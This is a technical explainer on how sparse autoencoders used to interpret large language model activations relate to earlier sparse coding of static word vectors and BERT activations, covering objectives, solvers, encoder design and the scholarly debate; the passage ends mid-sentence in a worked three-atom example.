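# How sparse autoencoders differ from the earlier sparse coding of word vectors and BERT activations

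## The problem both methods solve

Sparse coding rewrites a vector, which is a list of numbers, as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Between about 2012 and 2021, language researchers applied it to the vectors that represent words, and later to the internal vectors of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Since 2023, a much larger group of researchers has applied a close relative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the internal vectors of large language models. Both groups start from the same equation, but they differ in how they solve it, how large a version they solve, and what they hope to learn from the answer.

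### Words and tokens as vectors

A static word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that represents a word the same way in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and some directions in the space correspond to meanings. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The weakness of static vectors is that a word with several meanings gets only one vector, so "apple" has the same vector whether it refers to the fruit or the company.

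A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most later language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, that also depends on the surrounding tokens. The activations for "apple" can therefore differ between a recipe and a report on phone sales. BERT's base version has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, so it computes 120 vectors for a ten-token sentence, where a static method would look up ten.

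Many of the activations that researchers decompose come from the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use this term for the running vector that each token has as it passes through the network. Every layer takes its input from that vector through a linear projection and adds its own output back in. After layer *l*, then, the residual stream is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

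$$x^{(l)} = x^{(0)} + o^{(1)} + \dots + o^{(l)}$$

The activation vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Much the same is true of static word vectors. Anyone looking for meaning in either kind of vector therefore has to search among infinitely many directions.

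Nine months before that paper, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, relied on the same additive structure but didn't use the name. A transformer has skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. They reasoned that the vector at any layer is therefore a sum of contributions from all the lower layers, so they learned a single set of patterns for all of BERT's layers.

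Activations can also come from inside the MLP, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed these. A nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of the MLP activations separately, which makes single coordinates (neurons) more likely to have a clear meaning. Even so, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model the paper studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

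### The model and its objective

Both literatures assume that a vector *x*, static or not, has the form

$$x = Da + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a vector of *n* numbers. The dictionary *D* is a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns. Each column is called an atom and represents a direction in the same space as *x*. The code *a* is a list of *m* coefficients, mostly zero, that measure how much of each atom *x* contains. The error *ε* is the part of *x* that the atoms fail to reconstruct. Each vector has its own code but shares the same dictionary.

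Yun and colleagues illustrate this with the static vector for "apple":

apple = 0.42 "other" + 0.22 "mobile&IT" + 0.16 "fruit" + 0.11 "organism" + 0.09 "dessert"

The decomposition comes from *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. The researchers named each atom based on the words with the largest coefficients on it. For "mobile&IT", the top words are "ipad", "iphone", "ios" and "itunes". The sum therefore separates the senses that the single vector had mixed together.

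The largest term, though, is "other" at 0.42, which combines all the minor atoms, so the four named atoms account for a little over half of the word. The five numbers add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are shares rather than raw coefficients. Atoms in this work have length 1, so if the numbers were raw coefficients, the weighted sum could be no longer than 1, while the average word vector has length 7.2.

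Nobody hands the researcher *D* or the codes. Both have to come out of the data, by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\left(\|x_i - Da_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a_i\|_1\right)$$

over all the vectors *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The first term is the squared reconstruction error: subtract the rebuilt vector from the real one, square the differences and add them up. The second is the penalty on the size of the code, the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients (the L1 norm). The number λ sets the exchange rate between them. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts and nothing pushes coefficients to zero; at a very high λ the cheapest code is all zeros and rebuilds nothing.

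Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used this objective for static word vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same two terms for activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Faruqui and colleagues optimise each code directly, whereas SAE training optimises the weights of a small network, the encoder, that outputs the code.

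The objective also needs a limit on the length of the atoms. Without one, you could repeatedly double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues fix every atom's length at 1, Yun and colleagues cap it at 1, and Faruqui and colleagues add a small penalty on the dictionary. Most of these works also forbid negative coefficients, so an atom can be absent but never present in a negative amount.

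No theory determines the value of λ, so the researcher has to choose it, and part of what either method finds depends on that choice. Yun and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 3 and reported results for 0.27. Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs by the score on a word-similarity benchmark, considering only settings that left at least 90% of the coefficients at zero.

The papers use different terms for similar mathematics. Yun and colleagues call an atom a transformer factor, while SAE papers call it a feature or a decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues say that the decomposition is "not new" and is ordinary dictionary learning.

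### Why many codes fit, and how sparsity picks one

If a dictionary has as many independent atoms as the vectors have dimensions, every vector has one exact code. Both literatures mostly use overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than dimensions (*m* > *n*). Rebuilding *x* exactly then means solving *n* equations in *m* unknowns, and if there is one solution, there are infinitely many.

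For example, a plane might have three atoms of length 1, one horizontal, one vertical and one diagonal. The point (1, 1) is one unit of the horizontal atom plus one unit of the vertical, which gives the code (1, 1, 0). It is also about 1.41 units of the diagonal atom alone, which gives (0, 0, 1.41). Any weighted average of the two codes works too. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the L1 penalty, which is 2 for the first code, about 1.41 for the second and something in between for the averages. Minimising the penalty selects the code that uses only the diagonal atom.

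Even in this example, the penalty makes the coefficient on the diagonal atom slightly too small. The value that minimizes the full objective is 1.41 − λ/2 instead of 1.41, because shrinking the coefficient by that amount lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. This shrinkage comes from the objective, so a perfect solver would not remove it.

Treating the sparsest code as the meaningful one requires an assumption about the data. If "diagonal" is a real category, the code captures it. But if horizontal and vertical are the real properties and merely tend to occur together, optimizing the objective still selects the diagonal atom once it is in the dictionary.

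The L1 penalty stands in for L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, which is the natural measure of sparsity. Finding the code with the lowest L0 is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method for the general case. Some researchers in both periods drop the penalty and fix the number of non-zero coefficients instead. Arora and colleagues did this for word vectors in 2018. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a now common type of SAE that keeps only the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

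Compressed sensing, the mathematics of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements, gives a condition for recovering the right code. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) states roughly that if at most *k* of the *m* coefficients are non-zero, recovery succeeds with high probability once the number of dimensions, *n*, exceeds something on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*). For 10 active atoms out of 10,000, that is about 69 dimensions, leaving out a constant factor. But the theorem assumes that the dictionary is known, and researchers in both literatures are trying to find it. Learning *D* and the codes together is a non-convex problem, so an algorithm can settle on a dictionary that is not the best one.

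### From images to superposition

The method came from neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small edges at particular angles, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field offered an explanation in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They learned 192 atoms from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenery, minimising squared error plus a sparseness penalty. They tried three forms of the penalty, including the absolute value, and got similar results. The atoms were small, oriented, edge-like patterns much like the cells' receptive fields. Principal components analysis, the standard alternative, gave patterns spread across the whole patch.

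That dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by pixel count, though the method allows it. Olshausen and Field studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). They pointed out that the code is no longer a purely linear function of the input, because overlapping atoms compete to explain the same input. Reconstructing *x* from *a* still only requires adding up weighted atoms, but computing *a* from *x* is harder, and earlier sparse coding and sparse autoencoders differ in how they do it. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski treated the problem probabilistically, replacing the penalty with a prior that coefficients are mostly near zero.

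The work on language is closely connected to this earlier research. Faruqui and colleagues took the word "overcomplete" from the 1997 paper, and Bruno Olshausen is a co-author of both Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues. Faruqui and colleagues wanted word vectors that looked more like linguists' categories and worked better as input to classifiers. Zhang, Yun and their colleagues wanted to visualise what a vector contains. Zhang and colleagues also give a practical reason for using a large dictionary, which is that overcomplete coding tends to give more accurate factors at a given level of sparsity.

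In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al.) gave a different reason, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. (A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks.) Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference is small if features are rarely active at the same time.

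*Toy Models of Superposition* showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

If large models do the same, an overcomplete dictionary is more than a convenience, because it describes what the network is doing. Elhage and colleagues called finding it a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, though an enormous one. Their motive was safety, since a full list of a model's features might let someone show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users.

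The evidence for these ideas was limited. "Toy Models of Superposition" called it very unclear how much carried over from toy networks to real ones, and noted that others had speculated about superposition before. A year later, Bricken and colleagues still left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a handy description after the fact, and sparse coding would return a dictionary in either case.

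### The works and their dates

In this report, the earlier period begins with Murphy and colleagues, who built sparse word vectors from co-occurrence statistics in 2012. After work by Faruqui's group, Subramanian and colleagues used an autoencoder in 2017, and Arora and colleagues added a theory of word senses in 2018. In the later period, Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues scaled sparse autoencoders to leading language models in 2024.

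| Year | Work | What it decomposes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Murphy and colleagues | word co-occurrence statistics | non-negative sparse embedding |
| 2015 | Faruqui and colleagues | static word vectors | sparse coding |
| 2017 | Subramanian and colleagues | static word vectors | k-sparse autoencoder |
| 2018 | Arora and colleagues | static word vectors | sparse coding, fixed count |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | static word vectors | non-negative sparse coding |
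| 2021 | Yun and colleagues | BERT activations, all layers | non-negative sparse coding |
| 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | mainly residual-stream activations | SAE |
| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | MLP activations, one-layer model | SAE |
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | large language model activations | SAE |
| 2024 | Gao and colleagues | large language model activations | SAE |

The year 2023 is a convenient but imprecise dividing line between the older methods and SAEs. Subramanian and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2017, and Peng and colleagues trace SAEs on images back to 2011 and 2014. The older methods also didn't disappear after 2023. Bricken and colleagues tried several of them before choosing an autoencoder, partly because it scales to very large datasets. In 2025, Klindt and colleagues still treated sparse coding as the general method and the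 SAE as a fast approximation to it.

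## Three views of what changed

Researchers disagree about how much changed when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replaced the older solvers. Some regard the SAE as ordinary sparse coding with a faster, less exact way of computing the code. Others see a break with the earlier work, because the researchers who chose the SAE wanted a weak method and explained why. Critics argue that the field gave up solvers, tests or findings it should have kept.

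### The same problem with a faster solver

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define an SAE as sparse coding, with the same objective, under one extra constraint:

$$a_i = f_\theta(x_i)\quad\text{for every } i$$

Here *f* is the encoder and θ are its weights, so one function has to produce every code. The usual encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. Statisticians call this kind of shortcut amortised inference, because training the function once spreads the computation needed to find codes over the whole dataset.

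The dictionary with a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal atom shows how the shortcut can lead to errors. Ignoring shrinkage, the lowest-penalty code for a point (*p*, *q*) with no negative coordinates uses the diagonal atom as much as possible, with a coefficient of 1.41 times the smaller of *p* and *q*, and covers the rest with one of the other atoms. A solver finds this code for any point. The usual encoder computes the diagonal coefficient from a weighted sum of *p* and *q*, and no weighted sum always gives the smaller of two numbers. Some weights are exactly right for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but any such weights add some of the diagonal atom to (2, 0) or (0, 2), which should have none.

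For a given vector, the amortisation gap is how far the objective at the encoder's code exceeds its lowest possible value. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) took the term from statistics in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. On the continuity view, this gap is the main difference between the two methods.

Bricken and colleagues similarly call their SAE's encoder a "linear, amortized approximation" to stronger algorithms. They also noticed the encoder behaving like a solver. Three of their atoms responded to different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) and pointed in similar directions. The encoder's weights for those atoms pointed further apart, which helped stop each atom from responding to the others' inputs. A solver gets a similar result by letting the atoms compete over several steps.

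Even the learned encoder comes from the older tradition. Gregor and LeCun published *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* in 2010, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces learned inference back through a "long history in sparse coding". *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that finding the code for a fixed dictionary under the L1 penalty is a convex problem, with exactly one solution under mild conditions. An encoder can approximate that solution.

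### A deliberately weak method

The main argument for a break from earlier sparse coding comes from the same paper by Bricken and colleagues, which describes the SAE as a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". The classic methods had serious problems with overfitting, and the paper gives two reasons for choosing the SAE.

One reason was scale. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors because they believed that describing a model trained on large and varied text takes a very large sample. In one of their dictionaries, many of the interpretable atoms were active on roughly one token in 100,000, so each would appear about 80,000 times in 8 billion tokens but only ten times in a million. A method that solves a new optimisation problem for every vector would have to solve 8 billion of them to go through the same data once.

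Bricken and colleagues' other reason was that they worried iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. An MLP layer makes a single pass over its input, without a search. If a solver needs a long search to separate two atoms, the next layer presumably can't separate them, so the atoms would describe the data without describing anything the network uses. They are sure that the network isn't doing exact compressed sensing, which is NP-hard. An SAE encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so they expected it to be about as good as the network at recovering features.

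This worry does not really apply to the work on static word vectors. A table of word vectors has no later layers, so it makes little sense to ask whether a solver has found more in the vectors than the rest of a model can use. The question only comes up when the vectors are part of a computation that someone wants to explain.

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition good if people can say when each atom is active and how changing it affects later layers, and if the atoms together account for much of what the layer does. SAE training uses no information about an atom's effect on the model's output. The researchers consider this an advantage, because they can then use those effects as an independent check on the atoms.

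Making the older solvers fast enough would weaken the argument from scale, but not the worry about their strength. The speed difference is still large. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 1.8 million tokens a second for a trained encoder and 13,000 for an iterative solver. The worry about strength is less certain than the argument from scale, since Bricken and colleagues offer it as a concern and don't show that a solver had found anything the network couldn't read.

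### Useful tools left behind

Critics of SAEs differ on which part of earlier sparse coding they want back. O'Neill and colleagues want better codes. They accept that SAEs and sparse coding share an objective, but they prove that the usual encoder cannot recover every sparse code that is recoverable according to compressed sensing theory. They call the limit to such a simple encoder "overly restrictive", because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They would keep the linear dictionary, which researchers need if they want to steer a model by adding atoms to its activations, but use a stronger encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that the code matters because a wrong code gives a wrong account of which features are active, however good the reconstruction.

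The appeal to NP-hardness is also weak because, as Bricken and colleagues note, practical solvers usually settle for a relaxed problem, such as the one with the L1 penalty, or pick atoms greedily. NP-hardness doesn't settle the more relevant question of whether a modest number of simple steps can find structure that a network with dozens of layers can't access.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) challenge the argument from scale in *DB-KSVD*. To find out whether a more sophisticated algorithm would find better solutions, they adapted KSVD, a 2006 algorithm that alternates between two steps. Their version first holds the dictionary fixed and builds each code greedily, repeatedly choosing the atom that best matches the part of the vector still unexplained. It then refits each atom to the vectors that use it. They argue that this now works for millions of activation vectors, far more than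 earlier versions could handle but far fewer than 8 billion.

The older literature also has theory to offer. One guarantee that Valentin and colleagues use depends on the coherence of the dictionary, μ, which is the largest overlap between any two atoms. If a vector contains *k* atoms, and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then its code is unique and standard solvers can recover it. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, have 2,304 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the coherence of a large dictionary can't fall much below 1/48, so the guarantee covers about 25 atoms per vector at best. Recovery can succeed beyond that limit, but the formula gives researchers a reason to check for nearly parallel atoms. Another result concerns data: under certain statistical assumptions, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of atoms. Doubling the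 dictionary would then take four times as much data.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make the broader complaint that current research is often "reinventing" the methods of early interpretability work in natural language processing (NLP) and "rediscovering" its findings. They describe two communities that studied language models in parallel. One came out of NLP and published at its conferences. The other, mechanistic interpretability, began with vision models, attracted many people worried about AI risk, and until mid-2023 shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Its popular guides often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe list sparse encoding among the NLP community's longstanding interests.

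Their complaint covers tests as well as algorithms. NLP researchers had spent years on probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's vectors. They added baselines after learning that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs are open to many of the same criticisms as probes, including the lack of evidence that the model uses what the method finds. Bricken and colleagues did take some of these precautions, comparing their atoms with atoms from a transformer with randomised weights and testing how removing an atom changed the model's predictions.

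Their related-work section cites earlier sparse coding work by Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Yun and their colleagues, so the fair complaint is about how much they used that work, not that they ignored it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) summarises how mechanistic researchers answered the general charge of rediscovery. They replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Even a Stanford blog post arguing for the older algorithms credits Bricken and colleagues with first proposing dictionary learning for this problem, in 2023, two years after Yun and colleagues had applied it to BERT.

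### Where the views overlap and where they conflict

These views are largely compatible. You can accept that the objective is the same, that Bricken and colleagues wanted a weak encoder, and that they would have done better with a stronger one. Mencattini and colleagues define the SAE as an approximation to sparse coding, but they add that the encoder "changes the solution class", which supports the view that SAEs are a break from earlier sparse coding. Training fits the dictionary and the encoder together, so the atoms may shift towards those a simple encoder can detect. Valentin and colleagues also support two views. They defend a classical algorithm, but because its benchmark results are similar to those of SAEs, they conclude that SAEs "do find strong solutions".

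The views conflict mainly over the amortisation gap. If an SAE is only a fast solver, the gap is an error, and any way of shrinking it that takes little compute is an improvement. But if the worry about strength is right, part of the gap is useful, because closing it could fill the dictionary with structure that the network never uses. Comparing reconstruction errors won't show which view is right, since a stronger solver could achieve a lower error in either case. Deciding between them would require testing whether the additional structure affects what the network does.

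### The questions that divide them

Five questions would help to decide between these views.

1. Does the encoder lose anything that matters? A gap in the objective might mean the wrong atoms, or only slightly wrong amounts of the right ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes the benefit of iterative refinement so far as "task-dependent", and points to the learned dictionary as a possible bottleneck.

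2. Does the input matter more than the algorithm? Between Faruqui and colleagues in 2015 and Bricken and colleagues in 2023, the vectors changed along with the method. If an old solver finds much the same atoms in new activations, most of the credit belongs to the activations. Yun and colleagues' work on BERT is useful evidence here.

3. Does size change what an atom is? Bricken and colleagues saw broad atoms divide into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, and they suspect that asking for the "correct number of features" may not make sense. If atoms keep dividing, a small dictionary and a very large one may differ in what their atoms represent as well as in how many they have.

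4. Do machine labels measure what human tests measured? Earlier researchers asked people to spot the word that didn't belong among an atom's top words. SAE researchers often have a language model write a label and then predict from it where the atom is active. An atom could pass one test and fail the other, and Bricken and colleagues themselves doubt that leaving the understanding of AI to AI would be fully satisfying.

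5. Did neglect of earlier work cost anything? Rediscovering a result can be cheap, and it may even help to confirm it. The critics' case is strongest where an earlier solver, test or finding would have changed what SAE researchers did next.

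## Computing the code: iterative solvers and learned encoders

Sparse coding has two unknowns, the dictionary and the codes, and either would be fairly easy to find if you already had the other. With fixed codes, for example, finding the dictionary is a least-squares fit. The older methods therefore alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. An SAE trains its encoder and dictionary together, and the encoder computes the codes directly instead of solving for them.

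### A trained parameter for every coefficient

Faruqui and colleagues trained each coefficient as a parameter, like a weight in a network. For 300-dimensional GloVe vectors they used 3,000 atoms, so each word had its own 3,000 coefficients. They trained the coefficients and the dictionary with AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that gives each parameter its own step size, which shrinks as that parameter's past gradients add up. For a given dictionary, one word's code doesn't depend on any other word's, so they could update many words in parallel.

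Ordinary gradient descent copes badly with the L1 penalty. The penalty pushes a coefficient towards zero in steps of finite size, so the coefficient hops back and forth across zero and almost never lands on it. The result is a code full of tiny numbers. Faruqui and colleagues got exact zeros from regularised dual averaging, a method from 2009. For each coefficient, it keeps the running average *ḡ* of the gradient of the reconstruction error, leaving out the penalty, and computes the coefficient afresh from that average:

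$$a = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\bar g| \le \lambda \\[4pt] -\operatorname{sign}(\bar g)\,\dfrac{\eta t}{\sqrt{G}}\,\big(|\bar g| - \lambda\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the number of updates so far, η is a learning rate and *G* is the sum of the squared past gradients. The size of the average gradient *ḡ* measures how much the error would fall if the coefficient moved away from zero. If it is no larger than the penalty λ, the coefficient is exactly zero. With λ at 1.0, their setting for GloVe, a *ḡ* of −0.7 gives zero, while −1.5 gives a positive coefficient proportional to the remaining 0.5.

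The non-negative variant also changes any negative result of the formula to zero. Earlier non-negative sparse coding forbade negative numbers in both the dictionary and the codes, but Faruqui and colleagues forbade them only in the codes.

They also wanted binary codes, in which each atom is either on or off. Solving for those directly is NP-hard, and with 100,000 words and 1,000 atoms it would involve about 100 million unknowns. Instead, they took the finished non-negative codes and changed every non-zero coefficient to 1. This discards the amounts, but the binary codes still scored 0.6 points higher on average across their benchmark tasks than the sparse codes with amounts, so knowing which atoms were active was enough for those tasks.

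These codes are only loosely sparse. The GloVe codes were 91% zeros, which still leaves about 270 active atoms per word, almost the number of dimensions in the original vector.

Giving each coefficient its own parameter suits a vocabulary, because a finite list of words can be used many times in training. The method would be impractical for Bricken and colleagues, who trained 4,096 atoms on 8 billion activations and would have needed about 33 trillion coefficients. They also never repeated an activation, so each code would have been updated only once.

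### A fixed number of atoms per word

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit, allowing at most *k* of the *m* coefficients for each word to be non-zero. They minimised only the squared reconstruction error, using unit-length atoms. They set *k* to 5 and *m* to about 2,000, for 300-dimensional vectors they trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

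Their solver was K-SVD, which Valentin and colleagues later adapted for language model activations. Its greedy coding step stops once a word has five atoms. The dictionary step then updates the atoms one at a time. It gathers the words that use an atom, subtracts what their other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits the remainders. It finds this direction with a singular value decomposition (SVD).

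If *k* were 1, every word would belong to exactly one atom, and the method would be ordinary clustering. Arora and colleagues therefore describe sparse coding as clustering in which the clusters can overlap, so a word like "tie" can belong to both a clothing cluster and a sports cluster.

Arora and colleagues found that limiting every word to five atoms worked just as well as varying the limit, for example with the word's frequency, even though some words have one sense and others have a dozen. They explain that the atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of its coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the vector at most. If a vector of length 1 has five equal coefficients, each can be at most about 0.45. With 20, each can be at most about 0.22, and as the number grows, real components eventually become indistinguishable from noise.

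The fixed limit still has a drawback, because the algorithm tends to use all five atoms even when fewer would be enough. Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. For "tie", the five atoms cover clothing, league seasons, match scores, electrical wires and opera singers.

This method's hard limit does not shrink the coefficients the way an L1 penalty does. Arora and colleagues also left the signs free, but most coefficients came out non-negative. They suggest this is because the topics a word appears in explain its use better than the topics it avoids. This result gives some support to the non-negativity rule that most of the other methods impose in advance.

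K-SVD eventually became available as a ready-made Python package, which *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (2021) applied to word vectors.

### Solving each code to convergence

BERT gives a word a different activation in every sentence, so there is no fixed list of vectors with codes to store. Yun and colleagues solved for each code from scratch, used it for one dictionary update, and moved on. Their solver was FISTA, a faster version of an algorithm called ISTA (the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm). For non-negative codes, it starts from a code of all zeros and repeats these steps:

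1. Rebuild the vector from the current code and subtract the result from *x*. What is left is the residual.
2. Take the inner product of each atom with the residual, divide it by a constant *L*, and add the result to that atom's coefficient. This is the gradient step. Atoms that match the unexplained part of *x* gain, and atoms that point away from it lose.
3. Subtract a small threshold from every coefficient and set any negative result to zero. This is the shrinkage step, and it produces exact zeros.
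4. Push the code a little further in the direction in which it has just moved. This is the momentum that FISTA adds to ISTA.

Without the momentum, and for the objective of squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, one round is

$$a \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; a + \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (x - Da) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2L}\Big)$$

The constant *L* has to be at least the largest eigenvalue of *D*ᵀ*D*, or the steps may overshoot. Multiplying out the middle term gives a more revealing form:

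$$a \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top x + \big(I - \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top D\big)\,a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2L}\Big)$$

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) calls the matrix in the large brackets the mutual inhibition matrix. Its entry for two different atoms is minus their overlap, divided by *L*. Each active atom therefore lowers the next score of every atom that points in a similar direction. Once an atom accounts for part of the input, that part no longer raises the scores of similar atoms, which is how one atom "explains away" another.

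Yun and colleagues processed 200 activations at a time. To avoid numerical trouble, they ran FISTA for 1,000 iterations on each batch, although it usually converged within 300. Their objective halves the squared error, so their penalty of 0.27 corresponds to 0.54 in the formula above. After each batch they updated the dictionary once, using an approximate second-order method, which adjusts its steps to the curvature of the error. This update gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary.

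They repeated this 200,000 times, processing 40 million activations in about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. At the same speed, the 8 billion activations of Bricken and colleagues would have taken more than a year. A well-funded laboratory could spread that work over many newer cards, so using the solver at this scale was expensive but feasible.

### One pass through an encoder

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes a code and a reconstruction in two lines:

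$$a = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = Da + b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The SAE subtracts a learned centre point, the vector *b*, at the start and adds it back at the end. Each row of *W* contains the encoder's weights for one atom, and the matching entry of *c*, usually negative, acts as a threshold.

The first line closely resembles a single round of ISTA. If the code starts at zero, the mutual inhibition term vanishes, and the round multiplies the vector by a matrix, subtracts a threshold, and sets negative results to zero. An SAE encoder does this once, with learned weights, so it has no later rounds in which active atoms could suppress their neighbours.

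For each batch of 8,192 activations, Bricken and colleagues computed the codes, the squared error and the L1 penalty, then used the Adam optimiser, another form of gradient descent, to adjust all the weights at once instead of alternating between codes and dictionary. They did this a million times. They found it important never to repeat an activation, so each one was encoded only once during training, and any improvement to the encoder benefited only later activations.

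Researchers disagreed at first about whether *W* needed its own weights. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the dictionary, using each atom as its own detector. They expected the directions that detect and represent a feature to be much the same, and tying also halves the memory and makes clear which direction to interpret. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, left the two untied. Neel Nanda, whose independent replication appears alongside their paper, trained an untied SAE on another one-layer model and found that the median cosine similarity between an atom and its encoder weights was only 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees).

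An encoder that uses ReLU can also produce dead atoms. When ReLU outputs zero, no gradient passes through it, so an atom that stops responding to any input also stops learning. Gregor and LeCun had noted in 2010 that a shrinkage function with a flat region blocks learning in this way. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead atoms at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, counting an atom as dead if it had been inactive for 12,500 steps. At each restart, they measured the SAE's error on 819,200 activations and pointed each dead atom at one of them, choosing badly reconstructed ones more often. They set the atom's new encoder weights to a fifth of the usual length so that it would respond only weakly at first, but each restart still caused a sudden jump in the loss.

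### An example with three atoms

A small example with three atoms of length 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows what the missing rounds do. The codes are non-negative, and the penalty is 0.2 times the sum of the coefficients. The input equals the third atom, (0.6, 0.8).

The best code is (0, 0, 0.9). It uses only the third atom, with a coefficient that is slightly too small because of the penalty. A simple encoder could instead compute the inner product of each atom with the input, subtract 0.8 and set negative results to zero. The inner products are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so this encoder's code is (0, 0, 0.2), which uses the right atom but with a coefficient that is much too small.

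Doubling the input to (1.2, 1.6) changes only its intensity. The solver's code becomes (0, 0, 1.9). The encoder's inner products double to 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so all three now exceed the threshold.

| Input | Solver's code | Encoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
| (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 0, 1.9) | (0.4, 0.8, 1.2) |

The encoder's second code contains two atoms that shouldn't be there, but it still reconstructs the input as (1.12, 1.76), with a squared error of only 0.032 on a vector whose squared length is 4. By reconstruction error alone, the encoder would seem to have done better on the second input than on the first, where it chose the right atom.

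The solver makes the same mistake at first. With *L* = 2, the first round of ISTA on the doubled input gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), with all three atoms active. The first two coefficients then fall by a little under 0.01 per round while the third rises to compensate, and the first two reach zero by round 96. FISTA usually needs fewer rounds because its momentum speeds up long runs of small steps in the same direction.

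Better weights would fix part of the encoder's problem. Suppose the first atom's detector has weights (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). It still responds to its own atom, but its score on the third atom is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its output there is zero at any intensity. Weights of about (−1.33, 1) do the same for the second atom's detector. Each detector's weights are tilted away from a similar atom, as the encoder weights were in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues. A tied encoder can't make this adjustment.

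No weights can fix the third detector, though. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the inner products of its weights with the first and second atoms. The third atom is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, so the detector's linear score on it is

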